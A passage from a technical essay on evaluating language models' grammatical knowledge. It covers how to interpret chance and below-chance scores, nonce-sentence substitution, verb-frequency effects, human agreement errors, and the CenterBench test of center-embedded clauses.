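A score at chance can mean that the network's design discards the information it needs. It can also mean that the information is there but the network learned to rely on something else. Or the sentences may be too unlike the training data, or the scoring method may be hiding what the model can do. Each pair of explanations calls for a different check:

| Explanations to separate | Check | Result that decides |
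|---|---|---|
| Discarded information or a learned cue | Train further on a few sentences like those in the test | Improvement on new sentences counts against discarded information |
| Discarded information or unfamiliar sentences | Swap subject and object in familiar sentences | Identical outputs mean that the information is gone |
| Discarded information or faulty scoring | Compare the raw outputs for swapped sentences | Identical outputs can't be rescued by any scoring method |
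| A learned cue or unfamiliar sentences | Divide the test by whether the cue gives the right answer | A cue produces high scores on one part and low scores on the other |
| A learned cue or faulty scoring | Score the same sentences in another way | Only a scoring fault should disappear |
| Unfamiliar sentences or faulty scoring | Score ordinary sentences in the same way | A scoring fault should show up there too |

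The Dependency LSTM's equations mostly explain its low score, because they show that swapping the two nouns can't change its output on any sentence. The test sentences were not too strange in general, since the other networks had the same training data and did well. The Dependency LSTM's scoring method also gave sensible results on Wikipedia, and further training on 500 constructed sentences barely changed its score. The network couldn't score above 75% because it discards the information that distinguishes a sentence from its swapped version. It did so well on natural text by using learned cues.

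One could look for the animacy cue directly in the existing test. About 46 of the 400 sentences should have an animate subject and an inanimate object that differ in number, as in *The teachers MASK the fern*, and about 46 others should have the animacy reversed. A network that follows animacy would score close to 100% on the first group, close to zero on the second, and 75% overall. A network that picked nouns by some unrelated quirk would also score 75% overall, but it would get about half of each group right.

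*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives a clear example of a model not using information it has. The paper's test set, HANS, covers natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It includes pairs such as *The doctor visited the lawyer* and *The lawyer visited the doctor*, which use the same words, but the second doesn't follow from the first. BERT, trained on ordinary inference examples, got 0% of these subject-object swaps right. The same version of BERT does well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT probably had the information it needed for the swaps, and that its training examples never made clear how to apply it.

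They then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data. Three of their four models now did very well on HANS, so their earlier failures came from having learned a bad cue. The fourth still failed wherever word order mattered, because it ignores word order and could not have done better.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) turned this into a general method in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They train a model further on a small number of examples from the difficult test, then score it on new examples from both that test and the original one. They attribute the failure to the original training data if the gap between the two scores closes, and to the model if nothing changes. For one model, training on 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap on inference pairs with a pointless "and true is true" at the end. Further training hardly helped on pairs with spelling errors.

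Relying on this alone has two problems. First, a closed gap doesn't show whether the model had learned a cue or was unfamiliar with the new sentences, since training on those sentences can fix both. Second, the model may close the gap by learning a new shortcut. Liu and colleagues closed one model's gap on a numerical reasoning test with 100 examples, although its performance on the original test fell. Those examples are unlikely to have taught the model arithmetic, and three simple rules were enough to get over 80% of the numerical test right. Lepori and colleagues' constructed sentences carry the same risk because a model may learn the first-noun shortcut.

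Unfamiliarity is easier to guard against beforehand. McCoy and colleagues used verbs that occurred at least 50 times in the training data in each relevant construction. For *The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer*, for instance, the training data should have included *believe* followed by a clause as well as by a noun. They also tested people on a sample of their sentences. Three linguists averaged 97%, while the average for 95 online workers was 76%, compared with the 92% that earlier researchers had measured for such workers on ordinary inference pairs. The sentences are therefore harder than usual, but the workers did about equally well whether or not the second sentence followed from the first, so they were probably not using the same cue as the models.

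How a model is scored is a bigger concern with language models than with classifiers. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the probabilities that six models gave to sentences with the models' answers to questions about the same sentences, such as whether each was "a good sentence of English". Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The answers improved when the question included both sentences of a minimal pair. A model can therefore fail a prompted agreement test even though its word probabilities follow the rule, and Hu and Levy argue that such a failure does not prove that the model hasn't learned the rule.

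Comparing probabilities can also mislead if the sentences aren't a minimal pair. Hu and colleagues point out that a model could assign a higher probability to *He went to the store herself* than to *Cordelia went to the store herself* just because *he* is more common than *Cordelia*.

### Why a score below chance is different

A score reliably below chance is more informative than a score at chance, because it points to a consistent wrong rule. A network that is wrong 80% of the time must be detecting the distinction being tested, or something correlated with it, and responding in the wrong way. Reversing its answers would give a score of 80%, which a network without the relevant information couldn't reach by guessing.

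On Wikipedia sentences with four attractors, the BiLSTM got 41.0% right, which is well below 50% for a sample of 556 sentences. The attractors, which all have the wrong grammatical number, were biasing its answers towards that number. With three attractors it got 48.4%, more likely because the influences of the subject and the attractors roughly balanced than because it was guessing, since that score fits a steady decline from 74.6% to 41.0% as attractors are added.

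On HANS, all four models scored close to 100% when the second sentence followed from the first, and in most cases below 10% when it didn't. The set contains equal numbers of both kinds of pair, so the average would be about 50%, the same as for guessing. A model that always answered "follows" would produce this pattern on HANS too. McCoy and colleagues could rule that out because the models did well on ordinary inference pairs, where always giving that answer fails. A tester should always make this check before inferring a more interesting rule.

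A score below chance also doesn't show which wrong rule a model is following. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2 on sentences like *The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red*. All four did worse than chance on *holds*, whose singular subject has a plural noun on either side. Without *near the cabinets*, they made almost no errors on that verb. Copying the number of the first noun, the nearest noun or the majority of nouns would produce the wrong *hold*. But the same rules should also fail on *The key that the men near the cabinet hold is red*, and there GPT-2 did not fall below chance. Lakretz and colleagues found that all the models made more errors with singular subjects than with plural ones, so plural nouns seem to influence the models' choice of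 verb more, which a test of only one version would miss.

Averages over training runs can mislead in a similar way. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct structural rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On test sentences where the rules disagree, a network that follows the structural rule scores 100% and one that follows the word-order rule scores 0%. They trained 80 copies of each network. With three layers, the copies clustered around 70%, so individual networks applied the rules inconsistently. With six layers, most copies scored 100% and some scored 0%, a split that could also average 70%.

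Networks can differ this much even when they score almost the same on an ordinary test. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on natural language inference 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary pairs, but their scores on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%.

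Lepori and colleagues report only the averages of three runs. This matters little for the Dependency LSTM, because no run could score much above 75%. Its average of 73.8% therefore rules out a run that had found the subject. The BiLSTM's scores on sentences with attractors have no such limit, so its average of 70.8% could come from three similar networks or three quite different ones.

### What the failure says about dependency grammar

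Lepori and colleagues conclude that constituency structure is more important than dependency structure for agreement. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the Dependency LSTM was given unlabeled links between words and added up the linked words without regard to order. Most linguists who work with dependencies would label *players* as the subject and *ball* as the object. Lepori and colleagues propose adding such labels in future work. This would fix the problem but also make the task fairly easy, since the network would only have to check whether the noun labeled as subject is singular or plural.

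Keeping the order is a better test. *Top-down Tree Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2015) describes a network for dependency trees that treats the words to the left and right of a head separately. It predicts the left words first, and an additional LSTM summarizes them to help predict the right words, so *manufacturer* before *sold* can help it predict *cars* after. A simpler repair to the Dependency LSTM would sum the left and right children separately and give each sum its own weights. In English that would be enough to tell *players* from *ball*, and the tree would still keep attractors at a distance. Such a network might do better than all four that Lepori and colleagues tested.

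The good results for constituency also have a caveat, since a parser supplied the trees. Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, studied a transformer that has to find the phrases itself. Its lower layers make each word exchange information mainly with words that are likely to be in the same phrase, and the phrases grow from layer to layer. After training on 51 million words and word pieces, the model joined *the* to its noun before joining it to the verb in 93% of simple test sentences, which fits most theories of grammar. But in 82% of sentences with an adjective, it joined *the* to the adjective before joining it to the noun, contrary to most theories. It was at best slightly better than an ordinary transformer at detecting agreement errors. Ginn found little evidence that the learned phrases were useful, so a design that only encourages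 a network to form phrases may bring few of the benefits that Lepori and colleagues got from supplying them.

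## Replacing words in real sentences instead of writing a grammar

The first-noun shortcut works on every sentence from Lepori and colleagues' grammar because the sentences all have the same basic structure. Real sentences are more varied. A tester can keep that variety by taking sentences from a corpus and replacing their content words at random. The results are nonce sentences, which are meaningless but ideally still grammatical.

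### How the substitution works

Gulordava and colleagues started from treebanks of Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. They used a program to find pairs of linked words that always match in number, such as a subject and its verb, with at least three words between them. They kept a construction only if the treebank had at least ten singular and ten plural examples. This produced two constructions and 41 sentences for English, and 21 constructions and 442 sentences for Russian.

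The program then made nine nonsense versions of each sentence. It replaced every noun, name, verb, adjective, adverb and numeral with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form, so it replaced a plural noun with another plural noun. It left determiners, pronouns, prepositions and punctuation unchanged. For example, *It presents the case for marriage equality and states* became *It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds*. The language model passes if it gives *finds* a higher probability than *find*.

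To avoid ambiguous words, the program excluded any form that occurred as a different part of speech more than 10% of the time in the treebank. This filter would probably have removed words like *plant* and *nurse*, which Lepori and colleagues' grammar includes.

Replacing nouns with random ones breaks the link between a noun's meaning and its role, as a PCFG does. But substitution preserves any information in the word categories. For example, the program replaces names with other names, which often refer to people, so some of the animacy cue may remain. Some treebanks also mark nouns as animate or inanimate. If the program matched that feature too, it would preserve the cue that the test is meant to remove.

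### Results in four languages

Gulordava and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next word in Wikipedia text and compared them with three simpler models. One always chose the verb form (or other word form) that was more frequent in the training text. Another was an ordinary 5-gram model, and the last was an LSTM that could see only five words at a time. Each cell gives the accuracy on the original sentences and then on the nonsense versions:

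| Language | More frequent form | 5-gram model | Five-word LSTM | Full LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 54.6% → 54.1% | 63.9% → 52.8% | 81.8% → 78.0% | 92.1% → 85.5% |
| English | 65.9% → 42.5% | 63.4% → 43.4% | 70.2% → 58.2% | 81.0% → 74.1% |
| Hebrew | 67.8% → 63.1% | 72.1% → 61.7% | 90.9% → 77.5% | 94.7% → 80.8% |
| Russian | 60.2% → 54.0% | 73.5% → 56.8% | 91.5% → 85.7% | 96.1% → 88.8% |

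The full LSTM lost about 7 points in three of the languages and 14 in Hebrew, and it stayed well above the 5-gram model in all of them. But the 5-gram model is a fairly weak baseline. It counts exact strings of words, and the nonsense strings had almost certainly never occurred, so it could use little except which form is more common. The five-word LSTM is a better baseline because it can treat an unfamiliar plural noun like a familiar one. Its window is just long enough to hold both members of the pair when three words separate them. On Russian nonsense it came within about three points of the full LSTM, so most of that test can be solved from a short stretch of text, but in English it was 16 points behind.

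In English, substitution removed a frequency cue as well as meaning. Choosing the more frequent form was right for 65.9% of the original sentences but only 42.5% of the nonsense ones. The LSTM's 7-point drop in English could come from either change. In Italian the frequency baseline hardly changed, so the LSTM's drop there is better evidence that it had been using the meanings of the words.

The English average understates the LSTM's drop on subjects and verbs with a clause between them, where its score fell from 89.6% to 68.7% after substitution. On pairs of verbs joined by a conjunction, like *presents … and states*, its score rose from 67.5% to 82.5%. Gulordava and colleagues attribute the low original score on these pairs to sentences such as *if you have any questions or need*, where the noun *needs* would also fit as the last word. Substitution removed many of these ambiguities.

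So on subject-verb agreement alone, the LSTM lost 21 points in English, three times the average loss. It also lost 21 points in Hebrew, but less than one in Italian. But the English result is imprecise. The averages imply that only 25 of the 41 original sentences tested subject-verb agreement, which gives a 95% interval of about ±12 points around the 89.6%. The nine nonsense versions of each sentence don't add new structures, because they change only the words.

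Gulordava and colleagues also gave the Italian test to people online, who read each sentence up to the missing word and chose between the word's singular and plural forms. They chose correctly for 94.5% of the original sentences and 88.4% of the nonsense ones, a drop of 6.1 points, compared with 6.6 for the LSTM. These people presumably knew Italian grammar, so a drop of this size doesn't show that the network failed to learn it.

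Some of the errors may not be errors. In the Italian nonsense phrase *orto di regolamenti davvero pedonale* ("truly pedestrian orchard of rules"), the final adjective is supposed to agree with "orchard", but both the participants and the LSTM tended to make it agree with "rules". The result, "orchard of truly pedestrian rules", is just as grammatical. In a sensible sentence, the meaning would normally rule out one of the two readings.

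### Putting an attractor in every sentence

Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, applied substitution to short templates instead of corpus sentences. They took the templates from Marvin and Linzen and filled them with random words from lists of 2,636 noun pairs and 444 verb pairs. They generated 10,000 sentences from each template, half with a singular verb and half with a plural one. Any noun between the subject and the verb had the opposite number from the subject. The determiners were words like *the* and *my*, which have the same form before singular and plural nouns.

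BERT stayed near its usual accuracy on most templates without an attractor, such as *The window fails*. It did worse on sentences like *The prisons insist the surprise happens*, in which *the surprise* can at first look like an object. Adding *that* after *insist* made the structure clear, and BERT then did well.

BERT's accuracy fell close to chance on all four templates with an attractor. These templates include prepositional phrases, as in *The gift in the origins reflects*, and relative clauses, as in *The passion that identifies the sellers binds*. BERT had done well on the same structures with Marvin and Linzen's sensible words.

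Chance is 50% on these four templates because the two nouns always differ in number. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would score zero, and one that matched it to the first noun would score 100%, so BERT did neither consistently. Its score could mean that the subject and the attractor had about equal influence, or that BERT chose the more common verb form whenever it couldn't identify the subject.

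To find out which words mattered, Lasri and colleagues collected Wikipedia sentences that fit the templates and replaced the words in one position at a time. In sentences without an attractor, no single replacement hurt performance much. In sentences with an attractor, replacing the subject had little effect, but replacing the verb or the words just before it could hurt performance a lot. In a sentence like *The mouse that the cats chase runs*, *chase* would therefore matter more than *mouse*, even though *mouse* determines whether the verb should be *run* or *runs*.

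Lasri and colleagues suspect that BERT had partly memorized word sequences. In support of this, BERT often did better on the Wikipedia sentences, which came from its training text, than on Marvin and Linzen's equally sensible ones. Memorization could explain why BERT did worse when *chase* was replaced. When the tested verb itself was replaced, BERT may also have done worse because one form of the new verb was much more common than the other.

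Two of the sample sentences that Lasri and colleagues print contain agreement errors. One marks *flows* as the correct verb in *The bombings that the tune picks flows*, where it should be *flow*. The other, *The decrees the cage examine happen*, should have *examines*. These may be typos in the table. If the program itself made such errors, faulty test sentences would explain part of BERT's poor result on two of the four attractor templates. The samples for the other two templates are correct. The data are public, so anyone could check.

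### Why the two studies differ

The choice of model doesn't explain the difference. BERT got 83% on Gulordava and colleagues' English nonsense sentences in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*.

The share of sentences with attractors could explain much of it. Gulordava and colleagues kept the number of every noun, so a nonsense sentence has an attractor only if the original had one. Suppose a model is always right without an attractor and right half the time with one. If a third of the sentences have attractors, it will score

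2/3 × 100% + 1/3 × 50% = 83%.

The one-third figure is an assumption chosen to fit the results, but it shows that the same ability could produce a respectable average on one test and a chance score on the hard templates of the other.

Gulordava and colleagues' sentences also contain more clues to whether the verb should be singular or plural. A word like *these* before the subject shows that the subject is plural, and where two verbs are joined, the first already has the right ending.

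A third difference concerns which verbs can take an object. *It stays the shuttle* is odd in grammar as well as meaning, because *stay* doesn't normally take an object like that. Gulordava and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is probably worse in short templates. Lasri and colleagues drew all their verbs from one list, whether or not the verb could take an object. With *happens* in the relative clause, this would produce something like *the passion that happens the sellers binds*, where *the sellers* has no possible role, so a model's failure to find the sentence's structure shouldn't count much against it.

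Lasri and colleagues therefore have good evidence that how well BERT handles agreement depends on which words fill a sentence. They can't tell whether BERT needs familiar combinations of words or only verbs that fit their positions. A cleaner design would match the verbs to the structure and randomize only the nouns. Lepori and colleagues' grammar does this in effect, because all 17 of its verbs can take an object.

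### Rare verbs and lopsided verbs

Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, came close to that design. They used only verbs that can take an object. They checked 600 Wikipedia sentences by hand and kept 56 that would stay grammatical with any of their subjects and verbs and contained no other clue to whether the verb should be singular or plural. Combining these with 200 nouns and 336 verbs, in the singular and the plural, gave 7,526,400 sentences. They also trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia, so they could count how often each word appeared in its training data.

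This BERT made errors on 3.2% of natural sentences and 16.8% of nonsense ones. Most of the random subjects had never occurred with their verbs in training, but this explains very little of the gap. The model got 15.6% of nonsense sentences wrong when the subject and verb had occurred together somewhere in training, and 17.6% when they had not.

The frequency of the verb forms mattered far more. When the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, BERT made errors on 2.2% of the nonsense sentences. When the wrong form was at least 16 times as common, it made errors on 62.5%, worse than guessing. *Combat*, for example, occurs 102 times as often as *combats*, partly because it is also a noun.

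Common verbs could differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency, so Wei and colleagues changed the training text. They removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs, put back a fixed number and trained BERT again. With equal numbers of singular and plural forms, errors fell steadily as the number of examples of each form rose from one to 10,000. When they kept the number of examples of one form constant and added more of the other, BERT made more errors on the first.

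These two effects seem to have different causes. Wei and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from BERT's internal vectors whether a verb was singular or plural. The classifiers often failed with rare verbs, which suggests that BERT hadn't learned the number of those forms. With verbs that had one form much more common than the other, the classifiers did no worse as the imbalance grew, but BERT increasingly predicted the more common form. In those cases, BERT's preference for the frequent form overrode the number information available in its vectors.

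A fall in accuracy on nonce sentences can therefore come from the new verbs, even if the model never relied on word pairings. Using equal numbers of singular and plural sentences stops a preference for one form from raising the score, but a model that always chooses *combat* will still get half the *combat* sentences wrong. Testers should choose verbs whose two forms are about equally common, or at least report results separately for verbs whose forms aren't.

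Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, approached the verb problem from the other side. They left sensible sentences intact and tried out around a thousand verbs in the position being tested. Let P₊(v) be the probability that a model gives to the correct form of verb v, and P₋(v) the probability of the wrong form. They calculated two scores:

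equally weighted score = share of verbs for which P₊(v) > P₋(v)

model-weighted score = Σ P₊(v) / Σ (P₊(v) + P₋(v))

The first measure gives every verb equal weight, so it shows how generally the model gets agreement right. The second is the probability that the model would produce a correct form if it generated one of these verbs itself, so verbs it would hardly ever use in that position affect the result very little.

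On sentences with a prepositional phrase after the subject, one version of BERT got 93% right with the few verbs in Marvin and Linzen's templates. Its equally weighted score was 83% and its model-weighted score was 91%. For GPT-2, the three scores were 96%, 76% and 84%. Scores dropped by up to 40% on verbs to which the models gave low probability.

A small set of verbs can also make a model look worse than it is. In *The senators that the skater MASK are young*, BERT wrongly gave *like* a higher probability than *likes*, and *like* was one of only three verbs in the original test. The verbs to which BERT gave the highest probability there were *meet*, *encounter*, *see* and *face*, and it conjugated all four correctly.

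Bacon and Regier (2019) had used a related method in 26 languages in *Does BERT agree?*. They hid the noun instead of the verb and compared the average probability of all nouns with the right grammatical features to the average for all nouns with the wrong ones. A typical sentence involved 1,468 candidate words, and BERT was right 94.3% of the time. Averaging keeps the result from depending on one pair of words. But high-probability words dominate the average, and the rest of the sentence keeps its familiar vocabulary, so a model could still use lexical shortcuts.

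BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019, so these scores don't measure current models, but the problem they reveal in the tests remains.

### Choosing between a grammar and substitution

The two methods control different things:

| | PCFG | Substitution in corpus sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structures | Only those in the rules | As varied as the corpus |
| Attractors | As many as the designer wants | As many as the originals had, unless the tester changes the nouns' number |
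| Clues in function words | Easy to leave out | Remain unless someone removes them |
| What verbs require | Easy to respect | Often violated |
| Natural comparison | Calculated scores for each shortcut | The original sentence |

The last row is the best argument for substitution. A nonsense sentence has the same structure and length as its original, so a difference between their scores can't be due to either property. With a PCFG, the tester has to compare scores on generated sentences with scores on a corpus that differs from them in many ways. The main advantage of a PCFG is that the tester can work out beforehand what a model would score by using each shortcut.

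A simple PCFG is likely to make a model look too good, because a shortcut based on word position can solve nearly every sentence. Careless word substitution can make a model look too bad by creating ambiguous or broken sentences, but it can also make it look too good if *these* or a second verb reveals the answer.

A PCFG is the better choice for testing only whether a network uses animacy to find the subject. But 17 nouns in one basic pattern are not enough to support a claim about English agreement in general. For that, hand-checked frames like those of Wei and colleagues seem the best compromise, although checking them is laborious. Wei and colleagues rejected 544 of their 600 candidates.

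### Do people need sentences to make sense?

Word meanings also affect how often people make agreement errors, so testing models on nonsense sentences may hold them to a standard that people don't meet.

Bock and Miller (1991) had speakers complete fragments designed to produce errors like *The cost of the improvements have*. A plural noun next to the verb had a large effect on the error rate. In 2003 Thornton and MacDonald tested whether it also matters if that noun makes sense with the verb. Pittman and Smyth describe the experiment in *The effect of the predicate on agreement error rates*. Participants saw a verb such as *praised* or *played*, then used it to complete *The album by the classical composers*. People praise both albums and composers but play only albums. Participants made more agreement errors with verbs like *praised*, which suit both nouns, but only when the subject was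 singular and the other noun plural.

Pittman and Smyth found the same with 60 students. After *The boy by the trees*, the students used the wrong form of *be* 11.7% of the time when they had to continue with *playful* and 18.4% when they had to continue with *tall*, which can also describe trees. They then chose a second adjective. After an agreement error with a word like *tall*, this adjective suited the wrong noun 17.4% of the time, as in *The boy beside the trees were tall and leafy*, compared with 5.5% after an error with a word like *playful*. So at least some of the speakers seem to have lost track of what the sentence was about.

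Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg (2022), in *Semantic Attraction in Sentence Comprehension*, found a similar confusion without any agreement error. They showed more than a thousand people one sentence each and asked whether a given verb could come next. For *The drawer with the handle*, 73% correctly rejected *cuts*. For *The drawer with the knife*, only 45% did, even though the drawer would still be doing the cutting. In a second experiment the figures were 67% and 43%. *Cuts* agrees with *drawer* in number, so the mistake is about meaning. People made it more often than the agreement mistake of accepting *open* after *The drawer with the handles*, which 56% correctly rejected in the first experiment and 70% in the second.

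These experiments show that people use meaning to work out which noun goes with the verb, but not that they need it. In all of them, the nearby noun suited the verb at least as well as the subject did. In a nonsense sentence, the words are random, so the subject fits the verb better about as often as the other noun does. The Italian results, in which people still got 88.4% right, are more relevant to such sentences.

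Even so, that average probably overstates how well people would do on Lasri and colleagues' hardest templates. On Italian nonsense sentences with a prepositional phrase before a participle, people got only 73.4%, and the LSTM got 71.1%. Attractors also reduced accuracy more in nonsense than in ordinary sentences, for both people and the LSTM. Nobody knows how people would do on *The passion that identifies the sellers binds*, though Lasri and colleagues planned to test this. They also note that some linguists doubt that human grammar is independent of particular words.

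Human errors are irrelevant to the claim that BERT's agreement depends on the words in the sentence. But to show that BERT's grammar is worse than a person's, researchers have to test people on the same sentences.

### Rewriting a whole corpus

Substitution can also produce training text. In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026) rewrote part of C4, a large collection of web pages. They call the result a Jabberwocky version, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, though unlike the poem it contains no invented words. A program tags the words in a batch of text, groups the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs by grammatical form, and shuffles each group, so singular nouns change places only with singular nouns and past-tense verbs only with past-tense verbs.

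Unlike drawing new words from a list, shuffling keeps word frequencies about the same and changes only how the words are combined, so it avoids much of the frequency problem that Wei and colleagues found. But the tags don't distinguish verbs that take an object from verbs that don't, so Mita and colleagues go too far in stating that the method guarantees well-formed sentences.

They trained one copy of a Pythia model with a billion parameters on natural text and another on the Jabberwocky version, then tested each on text of its own kind. Their measure of how much a model relies on word co-occurrence is

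loss on Jabberwocky text − loss on natural text,

where the loss is higher the less probability a model gives to the words that actually come next. They wanted to know whether this gap shrinks if a model first trains briefly on artificial strings. One set of strings, MP-STRUCT, contained brackets and labels for phrases, agreement and moved words, without any vocabulary. Another contained only interleaved brackets. The gap was smaller after MP-STRUCT than after the plain brackets, and Mita and colleagues suggest that the model had come to rely more on structure.

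The size of the gap is hard to interpret. Even a model with perfect grammar would have a higher loss on Jabberwocky text, because *dogs* no longer makes *bark* more likely, and using that connection in ordinary text isn't a flaw. Comparing gaps between models is more useful, but a model could narrow its gap by getting worse at predicting natural text. Here, training on MP-STRUCT first also lowered the loss on natural text compared with no such training, so the gap didn't narrow for that reason. However, it did not improve grammar on BLiMP, where the model scored 75.5% with MP-STRUCT and 75.8% without it.

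## Testing large language models for reliance on familiar word pairings

English scores on MultiBLiMP suggest that large language models get nearly all short sentences with a single attractor right, so these sentences no longer reveal much about them. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, even a Pythia model with a billion parameters passes 94.8% of items like *The key to the cabinet*. To pass an item, the model must choose *is* after the singular subject and *are* after the plural one. With so few errors, it is hard to tell whether they are related to how familiar the words are.

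Another obstacle is that most companies don't publish the text they train their models on, whereas Wei and colleagues could count word pairings in the text they had used to train their own BERT. Even public training text can run to hundreds of billions of words, and a search for *dogs* near *bark* would miss *hounds* near *howl*, which a network may treat as almost the same pairing.

A tester can put familiar words into structures so awkward that even a good model makes mistakes, then check whether the mistakes follow familiar pairings. The tester can also give a model words that its training text never contained.

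### Nested clauses with swapped verbs

In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) tested models on center-embedded sentences, in which one clause sits inside another. *The cat that the dog chased meowed* has one embedded clause, and *The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed* has two. All the nouns come first and the verbs follow in reverse order, so the last noun goes with the first verb. Deep nesting hardly ever occurs in natural text, so a model is unlikely to have memorized such sentences.

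Their benchmark, CenterBench, contains 360 sentences with one to six embedded clauses. At each depth, 30 are plausible and 30 are not. GPT-4 wrote the plausible ones and the researchers corrected them by hand. For the implausible ones, a Claude model listed typical verbs for each noun. A program then picked nouns at random and gave each noun a verb belonging to the next noun in the sentence, with the last noun taking a verb from the first. Starting from a doctor, a police officer and a lawyer, this can produce:

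*The doctor that the police officer that the lawyer prescribed medicine to cross-examined patrolled.*

Lepori and colleagues' grammar makes familiar word pairings uninformative, whereas in this test the familiar pairing is always wrong, because each verb's usual doer appears in the sentence doing something else. A model that matched each verb with its usual doer would get almost none of the who-did-what questions right.

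CenterBench has six questions about every noun, 9,720 in all. For *The dog that the mailman startled barked*, the easy questions include "What did the dog do?" and "Who startled the dog?" The medium questions ask how many entities the sentence mentions and what "the entity that was startled" did. The hard questions ask what led to the dog's action and what the mailman's involvement led to.

Madhusudan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and also tested versions that reason at length before answering (DeepSeek-R1 in DeepSeek's case). Without reasoning, accuracy over all the questions fell from about 80% at depth 1 to between 24% and 52% at depth 6. The effect of plausibility is clearest on the easy questions. Averaging the published scores of the three model families gives:

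| Depth | Plausible, no reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Plausible, reasoning | Implausible, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| 2 | 84% | 70% | 93% | 90% |
| 3 | 78% | 57% | 93% | 89% |
| 4 | 72% | 41% | 94% | 84% |
| 5 | 67% | 37% | 94% | 79% |
| 6 | 60% | 32% | 88% | 77% |

Without reasoning, the gap grows from about 2 points at depth 1 to about 31 at depth 4, then stays near 30. Over all six kinds of question, it rises only from 1 point to about 12.

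Madhusudan and colleagues report a larger headline figure, a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude, 22.6 for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek. They describe Claude's figure as the median of 36 gaps, one for each combination of depth and question type. The table above is a safer guide, because Claude's figure is hard to reconcile with their detailed results. Claude's gap never reaches 5 points on the medium questions or 9 on the hard ones, and its overall average is about 8, the smallest of the three. Perhaps 26.8 is the difference between two medians rather than the median of the differences.

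Plausibility mattered most for "What did X do?", where accuracy dropped from 78.8% to 51.2%. It made almost no difference (1.8 points) to questions like "What did the entity that was seen do?", even though these also ask who did what. The likely reason is that the model can pick the right verb by its position, without looking at the nouns. In *The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed*, the answer is *chased*, the next verb after *saw*. Taking the next verb always works, except for questions about the innermost noun.

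The effect reversed on questions about consequences, where 20.4% of answers were right for implausible sentences and 14.8% for plausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues take this to mean that familiar associations lead models away from the chain of events in the sentence. They may be right, but the answer key is debatable. It treats the dog's barking as a consequence of the mailman startling it, although, grammatically, the startling only identifies the dog. Similarly, when a police officer cross-examines a doctor who patrols, nothing in the sentence indicates that the cross-examination causes the patrolling. Because the scores are so low and the questions so odd, the difference of about six points is weak evidence.

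The human comparison is too small to help. Twenty-four volunteers each read one of eight sentences, one of each kind at each depth from 1 to 4, so only three people read each sentence. Accuracy on the plausible sentences was 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% at depths 1 to 4. Plausibility seemed to help at depths 2 and 4 and hurt at depth 3. Madhusudan and colleagues contrast this unevenness with the models' steady pattern, but each score rests on 18 answers about a single sentence. Even if those answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 72% would be about ±21 points, and one confusing sentence at depth 3 could explain the whole pattern.

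### Is plausibility the only difference?

The plausible and implausible sentences have the same structure but use different words. For the plausible set, GPT-4 chose simple verbs like *saw* and *chased*. The implausible set is full of longer phrases like *blared the siren at*, and one of its sentences ends "seated photographed read rights to lectured to delivered mail." A reader has to work out where each phrase ends before matching it to a noun, which would make these sentences harder even if the events were ordinary.

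Some of these phrases also contain nouns, which may affect scores on the counting questions. For a plausible sentence ending in *prepared his case*, every reasoning model counted the case as an entity and answered four, but the answer in the key is three. Models could also count the nouns in *delivered mail* and *prescribed medicine to*, more often in the implausible set. This may be why reasoning lowered Claude's score on medium questions at depth 1 from 95.0% to 82.5% for implausible sentences but hardly changed it for plausible ones.

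Rearranging the nouns would avoid both problems. *The dog that the cat chased meowed* is implausible and has the same words as *The cat that the dog chased meowed*. Madhusudan and colleagues considered keeping the plausible sentences' nouns and giving them implausible actions, but found it hard to make the results clearly implausible in chains of up to seven nouns. The difficulty is real, since almost any animal can *see* another. Still, a smaller set of pairs with identical words would be more convincing than a large set of loosely matched pairs.

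Because the program gives every noun its neighbor's verb, a noun's usual verb comes right after its actual one. This makes it hard to tell whether a model relied on a familiar pairing or miscounted by one. In one sentence, a bicycle orbits an ambulance and the next verb is *cycled around*. Asked what the bicycle did, Gemini answered "cycled around." Its written reasoning mentioned that the phrase made sense, which points to the familiar pairing, but the answer alone is consistent with either error. Shuffling the verbs at random would usually make the two errors lead to different answers.

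Even so, there is still a 30-point gap on the easy questions. Awkward verbs are unlikely to explain a gap that large, because the verbs are just as awkward at depth 1, where the gap is only 2 points. But nobody can say how much of the 30 points is due to plausibility alone.

### Missing syntax, or two kinds of evidence?

Madhusudan and colleagues argue that a model that really analyzed structure would do equally well on sentences with the same structure, so the gap measures how far it has given up on structure. This holds for a system whose analysis is certain. A system with an uncertain analysis has good reason to consider what usually happens in the world as well. If it combines the two kinds of evidence and they are independent, then

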